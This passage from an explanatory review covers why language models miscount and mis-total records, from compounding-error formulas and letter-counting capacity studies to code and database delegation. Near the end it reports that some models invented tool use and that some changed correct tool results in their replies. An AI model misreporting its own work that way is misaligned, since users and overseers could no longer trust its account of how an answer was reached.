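If comparing two numbers causes few of the errors, most must come from going through many records. The simplest explanation is that a small chance of error on each record adds up. Suppose a model handles each record correctly with probability p, and errors on different records are independent. The chance that it handles all n records correctly is then pⁿ. With p = 0.99, that is 61% for 50 records and 13% for 200. To have a 90% chance of handling all 200 records correctly, a model could make only about one error per 1,900 records.

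Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, offer this explanation for several kinds of failure, including miscounted words. They gave models a paragraph and asked how often each word on a short list appeared in it. With six words to count, GPT-4o solved 75% of the tasks when the paragraphs had at least 50 words and 30% when they had at least 150. OpenAI's o1 solved nearly all of these, but fewer than 40% when counting three or more words in texts of at least 2,000 words. Models had five attempts at each task, so they would probably do worse with only one. The results fit the formula, but they would also fit almost any other explanation in which longer texts are harder.

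### How errors combine in a count, a total or a maximum

The formula gives the chance that a model makes no errors. The chance that its count is right is somewhat higher, because a missed case can offset a false one. Errors can also bias the count, as in the example of customer complaints. If 20 of 200 patients have a condition, and a model misjudges 1% of the patients with it and 1% of those without it, the model misses 0.2 true cases and adds 1.8 false ones on average. The expected count is 21.6, which is 8% too high. The chance of an exact count is 19%, compared with 13% for a run without errors.

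If T of N records meet a condition, and a model misclassifies both those that meet it and those that don't at a rate of e, its expected count is T + e(N − 2T). This is correct only when exactly half the records meet the condition. On average, the model overcounts when fewer than half do and undercounts when more than half do. This is a problem because people often want to count rare things, such as side effects or suspicious payments.

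A longer list doesn't reduce the bias. With 2,000 patients and 200 true cases, the expected count is 216, still 8% too high. The random variation grows only with the square root of the number of records, so as a share of the true count it falls from about 7% to 2%. A second run on the longer list would therefore probably give a similar wrong number.

In a total, the size of each error also matters. Skipping a row lowers a total of positive amounts, adding a row twice raises it, and misreading an amount can do either. Two errors cancel exactly only if they are the same size, so the chance of an exact total is close to pⁿ. The size of the error in the total depends on which row caused it. If a ledger has 199 payments of $100 and one of $50,000, skipping a $100 payment lowers the total by 0.1%, while skipping the $50,000 payment lowers it by 72%.

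Most errors don't affect a maximum. It changes only if the model misses or misreads the largest value, or misreads another value as larger than it. If one misreading in ten produces a number above the true maximum, a model with p = 0.99 will find the highest of 200 readings 81% of the time. Nearly all its wrong answers will be too high, because a single 88 misread as 188 is enough to replace the true maximum.

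### A test with identical letters

The formula also determines how gradually accuracy should decline. Accuracy falls to 80% at n = ln 0.8 / ln p records and to 20% at n = ln 0.2 / ln p records. The second number is 7.2 times the first for any p. With p = 0.99, accuracy falls to 80% at 22 records and to 20% at 160. If some errors cancel, accuracy declines even more slowly.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, found a much steeper decline. They gave 205 models without tools strings such as "a, a, a" and asked how many times the letter appeared, to be answered with a single integer. They started with one letter, added one at a time, and asked once at each length until the model was clearly wrong more often than right. They then calculated each model's counting capacity, the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. The first wrong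 answer would have been a poor measure because nearly every model gave exact answers again at some greater length.

The median capacity was 50 letters in measurements that ended because the model counted wrongly, not because it ran out of output. The highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 in reasoning mode. Median capacity has grown slowly, from 35 letters for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median context window grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million. The table gives results for some well-known models.

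| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 445 | 404 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

Repeated measurements of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, so most of the differences between the two columns could be due to chance. The drop from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 5 is far too large to be chance, so capacity can evidently fall from one release to the next, even as models improve at other tasks. Dai and Fan didn't test Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

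They measured ten models five more times around their capacities to see how steeply accuracy declined. In the nine models for which they report the width of the drop, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% over a median of 26 letters, about a tenth of the capacity. Claude Fable 5, with a capacity of 317, was still about 80% accurate at 313 letters but had fallen to 20% by 345. Under the formula, a model that was 80% accurate at 313 letters would not fall to 20% until about 2,260. The formula also fails at shorter lengths. It predicts that a model that is right half the time at 317 letters will be right only 71% of the time at half that length, but Claude Fable 5 made only a few isolated errors before it reached its capacity.

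Only some of the wrong answers look like accumulated slips. Many were off by one to five, as one would expect if a model occasionally skipped a letter. But some models also made errors of exactly 50 or 100, or gave the same round number for strings of different lengths. In one test, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 47 wrong answers beyond its capacity, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low. When Dai and Fan asked for the count in words, the model still made this error, replying "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297. The error therefore doesn't arise from writing out digits, though it may arise in the model's reasoning before it answers.

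A wrong count may not be close to the right one, so a reviewer who recounts the last few rows to look for a small slip would not notice that a hundred records were missing.

### Why reasoning didn't raise the typical capacity

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning turned on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model generated 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. For half the models, the change ranged from a loss of three letters to a gain of seven. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two.

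Sixteen of the 77 models ran out of output tokens before they started to miscount, so their capacities with reasoning may be higher than measured. Dai and Fan quadrupled the token limit to 32,768 for those models. The median gain rose from zero to one letter, but ten of the models still didn't reach a clear counting limit. Most of those ten used all 32,768 tokens on strings of fewer than 110 letters, although numbering the letters would take far fewer.

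The researchers also examined 697 reasoning transcripts that led to wrong answers. In 434 of them, the final number didn't follow from the visible working. In 247, the model wrote out its own copy of the string, or a numbered list, and counted that instead. Some of these copies ran past the end of the original, and others stopped at a round number. One transcript contains a count to 1,000, followed by a note that the actual string still had to be counted. Some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so the full working may have been better than the visible part.

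According to Dai and Fan, written notes don't help if the model can't tell which item they refer to. A model that has written "40" needs to find the forty-first letter, which looks exactly like the fortieth. A person would cross out each letter after counting it. The same problem affects copying. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the string into a tool call, Gemini 3.7 Flash copied it exactly up to 420 letters and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448. Beyond that, Gemini dropped blocks of 50 to 200 letters and Claude added letters.

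### From identical letters to records

Records are rarely identical. A ledger row has a date, a payee and an amount, so a model can write a subtotal beside "14 March, Harris Ltd" and continue from the next row. Dai and Fan tested how much this helps, using tasks in which every step has its own text. In one task, three models started from a number and applied a list of additions and subtractions in order. Claude Sonnet 5 got essentially every total right for lists of up to 320 changes, the longest in the test, although it could count only 89 identical letters. GPT-5.6 Terra also reached 320 changes, although it could count only 115 letters. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 276 changes, somewhat fewer than the 352 letters it could count. All three looked up an entry correctly in tables of up to 1,000 entries.

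This task is much closer to totalling a column than counting letters is, and the results suggest that a model that can count only 50 or 100 letters isn't limited to totalling 50 or 100 rows. But even GPT-5.6 Terra, whose accuracy never collapsed, got about 5% of its totals wrong. Every line in the test also counted towards the answer, whereas users often want a total for one supplier or a count of late payments.

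Counting is harder for models that answer immediately when they must also pick out the relevant items. Dai and Fan placed a target item among others and asked six open-weight models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, how often it appeared. The share of exact answers fell to between 10% and 48%, at counts that the same models handled well when all the items were identical. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reasons before it answers, did much better on a similar task. It could count up to 326 digits scattered among other digits, about as many as it could count when the items were identical letters.

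Capacity also depends on the format. Claude Sonnet 5's was 89 when commas separated the letters but 19 when section signs (§) did. Across 16 models and 11 formats, differences between models still explained about three-quarters of the variation, so the test does measure something about the model. But users can't use it to predict how many rows of a particular spreadsheet a model will count correctly.

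No study has measured how steeply accuracy falls for a single question about ordinary records. Benchmark averages fall gradually, and some resemble the formula for compounding errors. In Roig's test with leases and field reports, Qwen3-Next-80B answered 92.6% of aggregation questions correctly with 110 documents. If errors simply compounded with the number of documents, it would score 77% with 369 documents and 64% with 637. It actually scored 80.8% and 59.6%. For Qwen3-235B, the same calculation predicts 86% and 77%, but the model scored 75.5% and 55.5%.

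Even a close fit would be weak evidence that errors compound, because the average score would also decline smoothly if a model failed abruptly on each question but at different sizes of the document set. This could happen if one question involved ten leases and another sixty. Errors on single records also explain only part of the losses on Oolong, since supplying the correct labels raised scores only modestly.

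### What limits a count inside the model

Researchers disagree about the root cause of counting failures, as Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, point out. One explanation concerns the number of different items. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the length of the list is the embedding dimension, d. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, compare d with m, the number of different tokens that can appear. (A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models.)

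If d is at least as large as m, every token can have its own slot. For example, with four possible tokens and four slots, "paid" could be (1, 0, 0, 0) and "late" could be (0, 1, 0, 0). Adding the embeddings for "paid, late, paid" gives (2, 1, 0, 0), and the model can read each count from its slot. If there are more tokens than slots, some embeddings have to overlap, so every "paid" may add a little to the apparent count of "late". Yehudai and colleagues prove that once m is at least twice d, this method's errors on some inputs grow at least as fast as the square root of the text's length.

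In another method, which works even when embeddings overlap, an attention head focuses only on copies of the token that the model is counting. Its weights add up to one, so each of c copies gets a weight of 1/c. The model then has to turn 1/c back into c. This is easy for small counts, since 1/2 and 1/3 differ by 0.17, but 1/100 and 1/101 differ by only 0.0001. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the part of the network that does this conversion must widen in proportion to the length of the text.

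They also derive a limit that applies to networks of any depth. Consider N copies of token A followed by another A, and N copies of token B followed by an A. Asked how often the last token appeared before, the model should answer N in the first case and 0 in the second. If A and B have nearly identical embeddings, the network has to amplify a tiny difference into a difference of N. For at least one such pair of sequences, the error must be at least

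N/2 − KR / (m^(1/d) − 1),

where R is the maximum length of an embedding vector and K is the most that the network can amplify a difference.

This limit is weak for real language models. With an embedding dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, m^(1/d) − 1 is about 0.003, so the formula doesn't guarantee any error until N exceeds roughly 700 times KR. K can also be very large, because it multiplies with every layer. The proof therefore can't explain why a model fails at 50 letters or 300 records.

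Experiments by Yehudai and colleagues further support this idea, at least for small models. They trained transformers with embedding dimensions of 16, 32 and 64 to count tokens, and errors grew as the number of different tokens increased. Larger dimensions and more layers delayed this increase. Among four existing models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, errors also grew with the length of the text, but Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5 did far better than Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. Yehudai and colleagues attribute the difference to training on code, mathematics and logic. If they are right, training has a large effect within whatever limit the architecture sets.

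A large vocabulary can't be the only obstacle. Dai and Fan's models failed on strings made of one letter and a separator, and Shaffy and colleagues show mathematically how counting can be hard with only two symbols. Their simplified one-layer model represents the count n as the position n / (n + γ) on a line, where γ is a constant. With γ = 100, the positions for 1 and 2 are 0.0097 apart, those for 100 and 101 are 0.0025 apart, and those for 1,000 and 1,001 are only 0.00008 apart. For the model to recover every count up to L after rounding, some of its parameters must grow in proportion to L. The model lacks the feed-forward layers that real models have, and the proof concerns which parameters could work rather than which ones training would find.

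The steps can eventually become too small for a computer to represent. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) considers two texts that are the same except that one repeats the last token once more. It proves that a transformer's final representations of the two texts become ever more similar as the texts get longer, assuming that information about position fades with distance. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, the representations eventually become identical, and the model has to give the same answer to both texts.

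Barbero and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, on strings of ones. Its most common answer to the counting questions was 100, much like the round-number answers that Dai and Fan found two years later. When asked for the last digit of a string of about 300 ones followed by a zero, it began to answer "one". It did much better with a hint that the digit might not be a one, so the model probably still had information about the zero at that length, even if it tended not to use it.

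Shrinking steps would make accuracy fall more steeply than independent errors would, but still less steeply than Dai and Fan measured. In Shaffy and colleagues' model, doubling a large count makes the steps about four times smaller. If four neighbouring counts share one representation, a language model can be right about only one of them. By this rough calculation, the string would have to double in length for accuracy to fall from 80% to 20%, but Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell that far with only 10% more letters.

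When a string exceeds a model's capacity, the early layers seem to keep a rough count that the later layers fail to turn into a correct answer. Dai and Fan trained probes on the activations of their six open-weight models to estimate the true count. Beyond a model's capacity, the estimate from an early layer still rose as the string got longer, though more slowly than before, while the estimate from the last layer fell.

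Splitting a list could help show whether errors on ordinary records are independent or come from a capacity limit. If errors are independent, a model is as likely to get four batches of 50 records all right as one batch of 200, because (0.99⁵⁰)⁴ = 0.99²⁰⁰. If the model instead has a capacity of about 100 records, it should get all four batches right but almost always fail on the full list. Shaffy and colleagues cite work by Hasani and colleagues (2026) in which splitting the input restored accuracy, as a capacity limit would imply.

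### Counting step by step

A model's depth may also limit how far it can count. Someone counting apples updates a running count with each apple, but a transformer processes all the tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers. If each update needs a layer, the model runs out of layers on a long list. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (Zhang, Cao and You, 2024) explains how writing out the steps gets around this limit. The model writes the current count as text, reads it back, and uses it to produce the next one, so in principle it can keep counting for as long as it can keep writing.

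In practice, counting accuracy depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Zhang, Cao and You asked GPT-4o mini to count a letter in random strings of a's and b's, with 1,000 strings for each condition. When the letters ran together, several often shared a token. Putting each letter in quotation marks, with commas between them, separated them. The table shows the percentage of strings in which the model counted the letter a exactly.

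| Format | Length | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters run together | 10–20 | 30.1 | 45.7 |
| Letters run together | 30–40 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Each letter separate | 10–20 | 50.7 | 96.8 |
| Each letter separate | 30–40 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

Separating the letters made little difference to direct answers on the longer strings, but a large difference when the model counted step by step. If a token contains three letters, the model has to identify them before it can update the count. Rows in a table already start on separate lines, so this problem affects letters in a word much more than records in a list. Tokenization also explains little of the variation Dai and Fan found between formats, since the number of tokens per item accounted for only about 1% of the differences in capacity within each model.

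### Different models, different mistakes

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) found that different models don't make similar mistakes on the same lists, which is evidence against one shared limit causing most counting failures. The researchers gave seven models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked how many items each list contained. The lists were of five kinds, ranging from common English words to random strings of letters and digits.

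Qwen 2.5 (32B) counted every list of ten common words correctly but only 5% of lists of eleven, for which it usually answered 12. Across lists of 10 to 15 common words, it was 77 percentage points more accurate on even lengths than on odd ones. Gemma 2 (27B) was also more accurate on even lengths. Llama 3.1 (70B) nearly always gave a number that was too low, while OLMo 2 (32B) tended to give one of a few mid-range numbers. None of this fits pⁿ, under which a list of twelve can never be easier than a list of eleven.

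Using more tokens per item didn't make the lists harder to count either. The random strings used about four times as many tokens per item as the common words, yet all seven models counted the strings more accurately. Qwen 2.5 (32B) scored 92% on random strings and 70% on common words. Ait Hou and colleagues note that the random strings are also more distinctive, which may make them easier to tell apart.

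The models' internal states also seemed to contain the correct count when their answers were wrong. Probes trained on the last layer recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of the cases the models got wrong, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled answers. Lost information is therefore an unlikely explanation for failures on lists this short, although probes can't show whether a model uses the information they recover.

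Similar mistakes can have different causes. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of one late component in each of three models that did worse on odd lengths. This corrected 20% to 25% of the odd-length errors in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma. The result is evidence about the cause, but the change doesn't work as a repair because it broke 182 answers and fixed only 84 in a broader test on Qwen 2.5 (32B).

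A much simpler change removed nearly all the errors. Ait Hou and colleagues told the models to write out the items one by one before giving the number. Each model answered 120 questions about lists of 10 to 15 items. Qwen 2.5 (32B) and Gemma 2 (27B) scored between 98% and 100% on both even and odd lengths, and OLMo 2 scored 100% on even lengths and 97% on odd ones. A version of Qwen trained to reason before answering still did much worse on odd lengths with the ordinary prompt, so a reasoning mode doesn't guarantee that a model will go through the list item by item. The researchers didn't test that version with the instruction to write out the items.

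These results are compatible with Dai and Fan's finding that the median gain from reasoning was zero. In a list of different words, "11. window" ties the number to a particular item, so the model can identify which word comes next, whereas "11. a" in a string of identical letters could refer to any of them. Most business records are more like the words, so numbering them should help more than Dai and Fan's results suggest. But Ait Hou and colleagues stopped at 15 items, and a numbered list of several hundred rows gives a model many more chances to skip a row, repeat one or reach its output limit.

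## Do reasoning modes, code and databases remove the errors?

Reasoning modes, code and databases remove some of the errors. Ravnik and colleagues found that reasoning modes raised two models' scores on private-equity spreadsheets by about 14 and 23 points, but still judged none of the ten configurations they tested accurate enough for unsupervised use. Reasoning did not increase the number of identical letters the typical model could count. Code and databases remove more errors, because a computer adds and counts exactly. But the model still has to select which records to add, and the total will be wrong if it selects the wrong ones.

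### A total of unpaid invoices

Suppose a manager asks for the total of unpaid invoices from April. The firm's ledger holds the six rows below, with dates written day first. A credit note reduces what a customer owes, for instance after a return.

| Number | Type | Date | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Invoice | 03/04/2026 | $1,200 | Unpaid |
| 102 | Invoice | 05/04/2026 | $800 | Paid |
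| 103 | Invoice | 18/04/2026 | $2,500 | Unpaid |
| 104 | Credit note | 20/04/2026 | $400 | Unpaid |
| 105 | Invoice | 04/05/2026 | $950 | Unpaid |
| 106 | Invoice | 22/05/2026 | $600 | Unpaid |

A model connected to the ledger first interprets the question. It then picks the columns it needs (type, date, amount and status) and the values to filter on, and writes a query to add the amounts in the matching rows. The database runs the query, and the model reports the result in a sentence. The database does the addition, but the model is responsible for the other steps. If the model gets those steps right, the database adds rows 101 and 103 and returns $3,700.

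If the model leaves out the condition on type, the database also adds the credit note and returns $4,100. If the program reads dates month first, 3 April becomes 4 March and 4 May becomes 5 April. The date 18/04 can't be read month first, so some software reads it day first without warning. The program then adds rows 103 and 105 and returns $3,450. In both cases the addition is correct, and neither total looks suspicious.

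The manager may also have wanted to know how much customers owe after credits, which is $3,300. Neither the question nor the ledger makes this clear. Google Research's *The anatomy of a personal health agent* describes a system that interprets the question in a separate stage. It turns a vague question, such as "Am I getting more fit recently?", into a plan for a statistical analysis before it writes any code.

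Work on hospital databases suggests that the same steps are weak. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a benchmark for agents that query patient records, identifies two main obstacles: vague questions and users' terms that don't match the database entries. In *EHR-MCP*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4.1 to a real hospital's records. The model consistently chose the right tools and did almost perfectly on simple tasks. Most of its errors came from giving a tool the wrong inputs or misreading its output.

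### Patient records with and without code

*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 2,931 questions about individual patients in anonymised hospital records. The records follow FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data, with a separate entry for each reading, prescription or hospital stay, often linked to others. The models could fetch entries over several rounds. In one condition they answered by reading the entries, and in the other they could also write and run Python code on them.

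| Model | Correct without code | Correct with code |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 20% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 16% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 44% |

This gain comes largely from finding and parsing entries rather than from better arithmetic, since four-fifths of the questions depend on no more than two entries. Lee and colleagues also limited every model to 32,000 tokens of context, while the average patient's record has about 9,000 entries and takes 3 million tokens. A model could therefore read only about a hundred entries at once, whereas a program could go through everything the model had fetched. A current model with a million-token window would probably gain less.

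Code lowered accuracy on one group of questions, those about hospital visits. When o4-mini could fetch entries only once, it answered 88% of these questions correctly by reading the entries and 55% with code. Lee and colleagues note that agents often counted every visit when the question was only about inpatient stays, which may explain some of the drop.

Their examples of failure resemble the invoice errors. One question was how many times a patient had had ostomy output since a certain date. The agent fetched the patient's procedures and wrote a program to count the ones with that label. It found none and answered 0 instead of 68, because the hospital had filed the measurements under observations. Another question was when a patient's respiratory rate first fell below 23 that day. The agent searched for a standard code, but the hospital used its own, so the agent missed a reading of 21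 at two in the morning and reported that no reading below 23 existed.

An empty result is the right answer to about 24% of the benchmark's questions, because the patient had no such test or drug. A user can't tell these cases from failed searches without seeing where the agent looked.

### How much exact arithmetic adds

In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) separated arithmetic from the rest of the task. They used 1,100 questions that each require one of 55 medical calculators, such as a formula for kidney function or a score for heart risk. Each calculation uses one patient's values rather than totals over many records. Qwen3-8B, a small model fine-tuned for the task, read each note and either answered directly or extracted the values and passed them to a program that GPT-5.5 had written.

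| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B answers directly | 69.5% |
| Program that GPT-5.5 wrote from memory | 73.3% |
| Program that GPT-5.5 wrote from looked-up rules and corrected on examples | 86.7% |

When GPT-5.5 relied on its memory of the rules, moving the calculation into a program added only four points. Looking up the rules and correcting the programs added another 13. Most of the improvement therefore came from applying the right formula, and a user who gives a model a calculator without the formula will probably gain less. The comparison somewhat understates what code adds, because Qwen3-8B had trained on more than 10,000 examples from the same calculators. Without that training, it scored 31.6% when working step by step.

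Zhong and colleagues sorted the best system's 146 wrong answers into 80 extraction errors and 66 program errors. In one extraction error, the model recorded no high cholesterol for a patient taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, so the program counted two risk factors instead of three and gave a heart score of 4 instead of 5. In one program error, the code checked whether a drug's name contained "cortisone" before it checked for "hydrocortisone". Since the longer name contains the shorter one, the program used the wrong conversion and gave a dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. It would use the wrong conversion for every patient on hydrocortisone. GPT-5.5 had corrected each program against eight random examples, but the fault remained.

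The split between the two kinds of error is inexact. When Zhong and colleagues gave the programs the correct inputs, the programs failed on about 56 of the 1,100 questions. If the extracted values were correct in all 66 program errors, those 66 should be among these failures, but there are only about 56. Perhaps some extracted values matched the answer key in meaning but were in a form that the program could not handle.

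People make such mistakes too. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) documents more than 20 errors in the original benchmark's official calculators, including typing errors that set part of a score to zero without warning. Zhong and colleagues used a corrected version.

Access to a tool doesn't guarantee better results. *Medmarks* (2026) compares a range of models on the medical calculators with and without a code interpreter and a simple calculator. Some models, including MiniMax M2 and Olmo 3 7B, improved a lot with the tools, while others barely changed or got significantly worse. Most of the models that got worse either never used the tools or used them and still calculated a wrong answer. Several Qwen models received the correct result from a tool and then changed it in their reply.

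### Errors that remain when models write code

*Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, July 2026) tested models on 414 questions about government data. The tables average 210,000 rows, too many for a model to read, so every model wrote a program. When run as agents that could inspect and revise their programs, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50.2% of the questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 53.4% and GPT-5.1 48.9%.

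Hasegawa and colleagues then classified the wrong answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Kind of error | Share of wrong answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing filter | 32.4% | Adding rows for "male", "female" and "total" together |
| Faulty conversion of data | 23.2% | Misreading day-first dates, or leaving "1,234,567" as text |
| Error carried over from an earlier question | 8.7% | Using a wrong result in a follow-up |
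| Faulty chart | 6.8% | A timeline that covers the wrong years |
| Wrong table | 4.3% | Using the file for a different year |
| Misunderstood documentation | 3.9% | Misapplying the definitions of the columns |

These shares add up to 79.3%, and the discussion of errors doesn't describe the rest. The two largest categories, which match the two mistakes in the invoice example, make up more than half of the total. The percentages correspond to about 207 wrong answers, so wrong filters alone caused wrong answers to roughly one question in six.

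Real users may see more of these errors than the benchmark shows. While building it, Hasegawa and colleagues discarded 19% of their candidate questions as ambiguous and another 30% because the data lacked the documentation needed to answer them. Some of the ambiguous questions asked about "the year" when the table had separate columns for calendar and fiscal years. A manager could easily ask such a question, and a model would probably pick one of the columns and return a number. However, the researchers also dropped the 6% of candidates on which four models agreed, which made the benchmark slightly harder.

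Accuracy also depends on how the data is presented to the model. In a simpler set-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the first ten rows of each table and got 31.0% of the question sets fully right. Showing it up to 200 rows lowered this to 27.5%, while a short summary of every column, with its range or list of categories, raised it to 36.0%. A plausible reason is that a list of categories that includes "male", "female" and "total" makes the risk of double counting clear, while the same risk may be harder to notice in 200 rows.

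The models also did much better when they wrote Python than when they wrote SQL, the standard language for database queries. On the 145 questions with text answers, Gemini scored 54.5% with Python and 24.1% with SQL, while GPT-4o scored 30.3% and 14.5%. Hasegawa and colleagues found more syntax errors and wrong columns in the SQL. The reference answers came from Python programs and the marking required an exact match, which may have favoured Python a little but is unlikely to explain Gemini's 30-point gap.

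### Code adds up only what the model extracted

When the records are prose, a model has to turn each text into a value before a program can count them. In the earlier example of customer messages, a program would still report 116 complaints instead of 100, because it would count the model's wrong labels along with the right ones.

Several systems therefore have a model read each text, or a small batch, and combine the results afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tested their recursive language models, whose code can pass pieces of the text to further model calls, on 50 Oolong questions with lists of about 131,000 tokens:

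| Method | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder-480B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the list directly | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| Code without further model calls | 36.0 | 43.5 |
| Code with model calls | 56.0 | 48.0 |

Zhang and colleagues report that without model calls, the code must use keyword rules, which are a crude way to judge what a text means. Code alone lowered GPT-5's score and raised Qwen3-Coder's, but each question is worth two points, so neither change is strong evidence. Adding model calls gave both models their best result in the table. It also raised GPT-5's average cost per question from 14 to 43 cents, mostly because of a few very long runs.

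The gain was much larger on questions about pairs of entries, where GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 by reading directly and 58.0 with code and model calls. A program can loop over hundreds of thousands of pairs without skipping or repeating any.

Letting the called models make further calls had mixed results. With three levels of calls, GPT-5 reached 58.0 on the ordinary Oolong questions. Qwen3-Coder dropped to 26.0 with two levels, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its frequent syntax errors. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also reports redundant calls that led to badly formatted answers, long delays and very high token use.

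Even correct extraction can produce a wrong count if a model describes the same thing in different ways. *DocETL* (Shankar, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o mini to label 733 declassified files on paranormal events. The labels included "UFO Sighting", "Category: UFO Sighting" and "Event Type: UFO Sighting", which a program would count as three kinds of event. Merging equivalent labels reduced the number of kinds to 83, from either 233 or 164 (the paper gives both figures). Either number would have made a table of counts useless. Names cause the same problem in police records, where "Officer Smith" and "J. Smith" may be one person or two.

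DocETL splits documents, processes the parts separately and merges equivalent names. Its optimiser looks for the sequence of steps that works best. Shankar and colleagues report outputs 21% to 80% more accurate than their baselines on four tasks. In one task, the model had to pick out positive and negative game reviews by their ID numbers. Optimisation reduced the share of IDs that did not exist in the source from 46.5% to 31.2%, so a program counting the reviews would still have included some that did not exist. DocETL also uses a language model to combine the groups, so it doesn't guarantee exact totals.

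SLIDERS does the combining with database queries. Joshi, Shethia and colleagues (2026), in *SLIDERS*, describe how a model chooses the columns of a table, fills them in from one piece of text at a time, and stores the source passage for each value. An agent then groups the rows that seem to describe the same thing, removes duplicates and resolves contradictions. Finally, a model answers questions by querying the cleaned table. Joshi and colleagues compared this with giving the same models the full text:

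| Test | GPT-4.1 alone | GPT-4.1 with SLIDERS | Qwen3.5 alone | Qwen3.5 with SLIDERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench (company filings) | 82.0 | 89.7 | 84.7 | 82.1 |
| Oolong (256,000 tokens) | 45.6 | 64.7 | 24.9 | 68.0 |

FinanceBench, the business test, has 150 questions, each about one company filing. SLIDERS answered about 12 more questions correctly with GPT-4.1 and about four fewer with Qwen3.5, so the database didn't clearly improve results on this test. The database helped far more on Oolong, where the answers depend on many entries. The GPT-4.1 version uses the smaller GPT-4.1-mini for extraction, so its gain doesn't come from a stronger extraction model.

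Most of the gain on Oolong came from reading the text in pieces. When Joshi and colleagues removed that step, their GPT-4.1 system scored 40.0, below GPT-4.1 on its own. When they kept the extraction but had the model read the table instead of querying it, the score fell only from 64.7 to 58.6. The database seems to matter less than the quality of the data in it, at least while the table is small enough for the model to read.

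Larger collections are still difficult. On 25 questions about 100 companies' quarterly reports, SLIDERS scored 60.2 with Qwen3.5 and 55.2 with GPT-4.1, and the best alternative scored 28.9. Without the clean-up step, the GPT-4.1 version fell to 35.8. The raw table had about 4.5 times as many rows as the cleaned one, so a simple count or total would have been far too high. Even after cleaning, only about half the rows matched a table the researchers compiled by hand, mainly because 16 companies still had several rows each. Joshi and colleagues say that exact counts remain hard because the system has to classify borderline cases, remove duplicates and put values in a common form before adding anything.

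### Does delegation settle the matter?

There is good evidence that models avoid some errors when they don't do arithmetic in text. In tests by Tian and colleagues, GPT-4o rarely got a health statistic wrong once its query had returned all the necessary data. In a study by Zhong and colleagues, calculators were right 95% of the time when they received the correct values.

The opposing view is that delegating the arithmetic only moves the error from adding the numbers to choosing which numbers to add. The wrong filters on government data, the missed ostomy readings and the small gain from programs that GPT-5.5 wrote from memory all support this view.

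How much a database query reduces errors depends on whether the records are already in columns. If they are, the query needs the same few decisions for 50 rows as for 50,000. To total unpaid invoices, for example, it needs the right document type, date format and definition of "unpaid". A model that reads the rows directly can make a mistake on any row. Using a query therefore removes the part of the error that grows with the number of records, which is a large improvement for long tables.

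With free text, the model still judges every record, so errors accumulate and can bias the count. Delegation prevents the model from losing its place but doesn't correct its judgements. Reading texts one at a time may make those judgements more accurate, as the Oolong results suggest, and storing the source passages makes the judgements easier to trace.

The errors that remain with code or databases can also be harder to catch by rerunning the task. A model that adds numbers in text may give a different wrong total each time, so a second run can reveal a problem, but a query with a missing filter returns the same wrong total every time. Once someone finds the missing filter, they can correct the query for all later reports, which isn't possible when a model adding in text makes a mistake on one row.

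Stronger models will probably make fewer mistakes with filters and dates. None of these comparisons includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and the best scores here are likely out of date. But even better models can't supply missing information. If nobody has recorded whether the amounts on credit notes are positive or negative, or whether "April" refers to the invoice date or the due date, the answer will depend on an assumption unless the user clarifies.

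### How to tell whether a product ran code

An organisation that uses a model can't tell from a reply how the model arrived at a number. The model's own account is also unreliable, since *Medmarks* records invented tool use among the failures. The best evidence is a log from the software that ran the code, showing the program or query, the data it used and the result. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* lists similar records as a benefit of using tools: logs of each call, labels showing where data came from, and intermediate results.

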